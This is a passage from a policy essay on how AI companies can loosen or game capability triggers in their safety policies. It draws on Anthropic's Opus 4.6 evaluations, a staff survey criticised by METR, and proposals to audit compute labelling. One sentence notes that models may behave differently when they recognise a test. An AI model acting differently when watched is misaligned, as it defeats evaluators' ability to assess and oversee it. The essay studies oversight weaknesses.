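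The strictest remedy is a one-way rule, under which a company may tighten its triggers but never loosen them. Anthropic's roadmap has a mild form of this, saying the company will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because the company cannot achieve it. A firm rule would have preserved the pause commitment, but also early mistakes, including a self-replication threshold that Anthropic no longer considered a good sign of danger.

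One-way rules also discourage ambitious promises, because companies that can never withdraw a commitment will make very few, and only ones that are easy to keep. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy had he known how much people would object to later changes.

A more limited rule would avoid much of this by letting a company loosen a trigger only for models whose training had not yet begun. Under that rule, Opus 4 would have had to meet the security standard as it stood before May 2025, and Opus 4.6 would have stayed subject to the lower threshold for AI research. The company could still learn from its mistakes, but it could not use what it learned about a model to loosen that model's triggers. As with Amodei's proposed wait, someone would have to decide what counts as a new model, preferably someone outside the company.

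## How triggers are gamed

A company can game a trigger instead of rewriting it, keeping to the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had gamed the American limits on diesel exhaust. Software in its cars recognised the official test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test, so the cars passed in the laboratory but exceeded the limits on the road.

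No public case involving an AI trigger is as clear. Outsiders can sometimes show that a developer tested a model poorly or read a rule in its own favour, but to document gaming they would also have to show that it did so to avoid a pause or restriction. An internal message might prove this, as might a long run of choices that all favour the developer. Without such evidence, outsiders can only suspect gaming, because an overworked team making honest mistakes before a launch can look much the same. Mistakes can let through an equally dangerous model, but better tests can correct them, whereas a company that wants a particular answer may find a way to get it from better tests too.

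### How a costly consequence bends judgment

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky complains that under Anthropic's old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities that would have required a pause, such as helping states build weapons. He denies that the company made any unreasonable calls.

He had an interest in both parts of this account, because the pressure supported the new policy he was defending, which removed the obligation to pause, and the denial favored the company he worked for. But both parts could well be true. Suppose a neutral reading of the evidence gives a 30% chance that a model has crossed a line. The staff then make five judgment calls, such as whether to discount a test whose questions may have leaked, and each time they choose a defensible reading that lowers the current estimate by a fifth. The estimate falls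 to about 10%, although no single call was unreasonable.

The size of the consequence also affects how much evidence a self-interested company would want. Let *K* be what the company loses by declaring that a model has crossed a line, and *E* what it expects to lose if it keeps quiet about a model that really has. If *p* is the probability of a crossing, the company gains by declaring one only when *p* × *E* > *K*, or

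*p* > *K* / *E*

If *E* is 20 and the required action is a filter that costs 1, the company declares a crossing when the probability is above 5%. If the action is a pause that costs 15, it waits for 75%. At a cost of 30, the threshold would be 150%, so no evidence would be enough. Executives who care about harm to other people will declare a crossing sooner, but a higher cost still makes them less willing to declare one.

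A burdensome rule can distort the response to a finding as well as the finding itself. Karnofsky warns that when staff think a required safeguard is unreasonable, they may work hard to meet the wording of the requirement while neglecting its purpose. He calls this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

### Testing too weakly or too late

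A developer can miss a capability by not testing hard enough for it. One task in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 8 hours to make it 200 times as fast and about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. The model's best result was 190 times with the company's standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one. If Anthropic had tried only the standard scaffold, it could have truthfully reported that the model fell short of the 8-hour level, even though the model could pass the 40-hour level with better software.

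Anthropic published both figures, so this was not gaming. But developers often limit testing to save resources, without meaning to hide anything. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 conference held by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists weaknesses in the field, including evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment.

Test conditions can also change from one model to the next. In a test for Anthropic's threshold on state weapons programmes, biologists with doctorates tried to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus with a model's help. Those using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors, against 5.6 for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic cited the slightly worse result as a reason to conclude that the new model was below the threshold. But the people using Opus 4.6 had three days for the task, while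 those using Opus 4.5 had four. Anthropic disclosed this and said it might explain some of the difference, but readers still cannot tell whether the newer model was less helpful.

A developer that tests only the final, most cautious version of a model could mistake a refusal to do a task for an inability to do it. Anthropic guarded against this by testing several versions of its model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and counting the best score any of them achieved.

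A well-designed test can also come too late to affect the launch. Mowshowitz says in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of the model, which he thought was only enough time for limited automated tests. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a good result less reassuring. Apollo Research, an outside group, ran into this problem with Opus 4.6 and did not have enough time to reach a formal assessment.

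Anthropic's staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. The company warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand, though it thought the risk was small for this model.

A trigger could require that outside testers have the finished model for a fixed number of days before launch. This would deal with both haste and deliberate delay, without anyone having to prove why the tests were late.

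### Choosing which tests count

A developer that runs many tests has to decide which ones matter. Anthropic had registered a threshold for the virus trial in advance. An average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, among people using the model would be an important sign of growing capability. After more analysis and advice from experts, Anthropic changed the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a laboratory.

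Lowering the threshold from 4.5 errors to 1.8 loosened the trigger, because a model has to be much better to get its users below 1.8. The reason for the change is plausible, since a protocol with four critical errors will probably fail. The change also didn't affect Opus 4.6, whose users made too many errors to meet either threshold. However, there are grounds to suspect gaming, though not proof, because the users of Opus 4.5 had come within about one error of the old threshold, and this was one of the thresholds where Karnofsky felt the pressure. A later model whose users averaged three errors would have been an important sign under the old threshold but not under the new one.

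On other biology tests, Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six of a set of computational biology tasks, and it beat human experts on another set. Anthropic concluded that these tests could no longer provide reassurance, but not that the model was over the capability threshold, because the tests are easier than the real task. Mowshowitz objected that this approach lets a model pass even a test meant to show danger without the company concluding that it is dangerous. If the company responds to every alarming score only by running another test, it can keep testing until the model fails one.

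Anthropic did not always use favorable test results to avoid its policy's requirements. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard software problems, just short of the 22.5 that would have indicated it had reached the company's "checkpoint" for autonomous work. Anthropic met the checkpoint's requirements anyway, as it had for earlier models, though a company trying to game its policy would presumably have cited the score as a reason not to.

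### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 of its technical staff.

Anthropic asked 16 people whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

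The question was badly suited to ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been none out of 16. Mowshowitz made the same objection, arguing that even a 10% chance should have been enough to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

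The follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. Some of the eleven might have imagined a harder threshold than the real one, just as some of the five might have imagined an easier one, but Anthropic had no follow-up that would have revealed this. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

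METR found other problems in the wording. The survey opened by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached level 4, and a heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Staff might have taken this as a hint about the expected answer. One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

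Anthropic set no number of positive answers that would trigger the rule. It said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many positive answers, from most or all parts of the company. Without a number, the company could decide how many were enough after seeing the answers, though two or even five out of 16 might reasonably fall short of "many".

Mowshowitz also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. He complained that Anthropic was "marking their own homework" and saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considered the survey "against the spirit" of the original policy and thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt.

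Anthropic asked its staff because it thought that observing how a model affects real research could be more accurate and more efficient than using a fixed set of tasks. It deliberately included people who were not heavy users, since heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but it recognised that people who use a model less also know less about it. It followed up with the five people because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. Some had said, for example, that the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help.

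The staff also reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when it learned something new and keeping track of large bodies of code. These specific criticisms are better evidence than a yes-or-no answer about replacing a colleague, because they can be checked against the model's work.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied largely on other evidence. This included its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research during months of public use. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to launch.

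The survey was therefore poor evidence for a conclusion that was probably right. It also didn't spare Anthropic a pause, at least under the policy then in force. Crossing this threshold would have required level 3 security, which the company already had, and an affirmative case. Anthropic was already preparing a similar report, partly so that its compliance would not depend on a judgment this subjective. Outsiders know about the five dissenting answers because the company published them. The episode looks more like motivated reasoning or haste than deliberate gaming.

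METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. Anthropic could also have contacted all 16 people, or a random selection of them, and decided beforehand which result would count as crossing the threshold.

### Relabelling, and a definition meant to prevent it

A company can also avoid a rule by relabeling a model or an activity. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it interpreted its own framework in a way that exempted the model from a requirement for extra safeguards, though it may have meant the rule that way all along.

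Relabelling would be a bigger problem under limits on how much computing power companies may spend on making AI more capable. A company could keep to such a limit by describing some of that work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would survive this. They want it to meet three requirements:

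- restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress;
- this must remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction;
- reasonable experts must largely agree on how to classify a given activity.

The simplest definition of capabilities work that meets all three criteria would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one so that companies can use their remaining computing power to improve safety and people outside the companies can still use the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. They accept that the boundary will be fuzzy, and when in doubt they would count an activity as capabilities work, because wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than exempting one that speeds up AI. They largely ignore activities that use very little computing power.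 If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

Counting doubtful cases against a company is a sensible rule for people who will look for loopholes, because a clever description then gains the company little. But much safety research also makes models more useful, so it would have to compete with other research for the same restricted computing power, and a company might cut the safety work first. The proposal dates only from 17 November 2026, so nobody has yet had much reason to try to evade it.

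A limit on capabilities research would require someone to check how companies label their computing work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all of this work and publish regular breakdowns, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company that now uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities research would cut that to 20%. If it used another 10% for capabilities research but labelled it as something else, it would be doing 50% more of this research than the limit allowed.

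Dean and Larsen note that this can happen without explicit deception, since many projects are hard to classify. They suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the work labelled as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10% of that work were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45% for one report but about 95% over five.

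The company's own description of a mislabelled project may not reveal the mislabelling, so the auditor also needs to see the code and data. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability, starting with California's SB 53. They think the chief executive and the board would then check the figures carefully to protect themselves.

### Outside testers and several indicators

Outside testers have less reason to want a particular answer, and they can correct errors even when they agree with the company. After METR raised the problem of the respondent who had not answered, it expected Anthropic to revise its account of the survey. But METR began its formal review only on 6 March, when the model was already in public use, so the review had no effect on the launch, though it could improve the company's next assessment.

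Giving evaluators more access would make triggers harder to game. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "employee-like access" for evaluators inside the companies among the principles for an American law in Amodei's proposal. Evaluators with that access could find out whether the company had run a stronger test and left it out of the report. But they would also depend on the company's cooperation every day, and might become reluctant to offend the people they work beside.

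Several indicators are harder to game than one because a company would have to influence all of them. METR recommended that Anthropic also report how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient and how much it spent on different inputs to AI research. Staff who don't want to say a model could replace a colleague would find it harder to explain away a sharp change in those figures.

Anthropic had several indicators for Opus 4.6. Most of its automated tests crossed their thresholds, the survey did not, and the company relied on the survey. Having more indicators can make gaming easier if the company can choose which ones to rely on after seeing the results. A rule that required action when any one indicator crossed its threshold would prevent this but cause more false alarms. With four independent indicators that each give a false alarm 5% of the time, about 19% of harmless models would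 set off at least one. That rate is probably acceptable if the required action is an outside review, but much less so if it is a pause.

### Milder consequences

Karnofsky's remedy is to avoid attaching "excessive/unreasonable" consequences to a bad finding, which he expects will make it easier for staff to report honestly. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is. He relies on ordinary incentives, such as embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews, to get staff to meet the goals in the company's roadmap. He concedes that these are weaker than the prospect of having to stop training new models.

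One objection is that a trigger may not accomplish much if nobody minds setting it off. A company could truthfully report that its model is dangerous and then release it. Some people at Anthropic doubted that the company's roadmap would be as powerful as its old commitments, and Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment".

The invented figures below illustrate each side's position. A trigger's protection depends on how often someone declares that a dangerous model has crossed the threshold and on how much harm the required action then prevents.

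| Required action | Who decides | Dangerous models declared | Harm prevented once declared | Harm prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The company | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Safeguards and a public report | The company | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Pause | An outsider | 80% | 90% | 72% |

With these numbers, Karnofsky is right that a milder consequence does more good if the company itself decides whether its models are dangerous. But if the company would declare half of its dangerous models even though doing so triggers a pause, the harsh rule would prevent 45% of the harm and the mild rule would be the worse choice. An impartial judge makes a harsh rule more useful, but only if the company gives the judge honest evidence.

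Events in 2026 fit both views. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for accelerated research only after it removed the duty to pause, as Karnofsky would predict. But OpenAI warned about Astra in August even though its framework tied the Critical level to a halt, perhaps because staying silent would have been unusually risky so soon after the Hugging Face attack.

If a company reports that it cannot rule out a danger, a trigger could require only an outside review, with the reviewer deciding whether the evidence justifies a pause. Staff would still feel some pressure not to report, because they would know that a report might lead to a pause. Requiring the same review if the company failed to report by a fixed date could reduce that pressure further.
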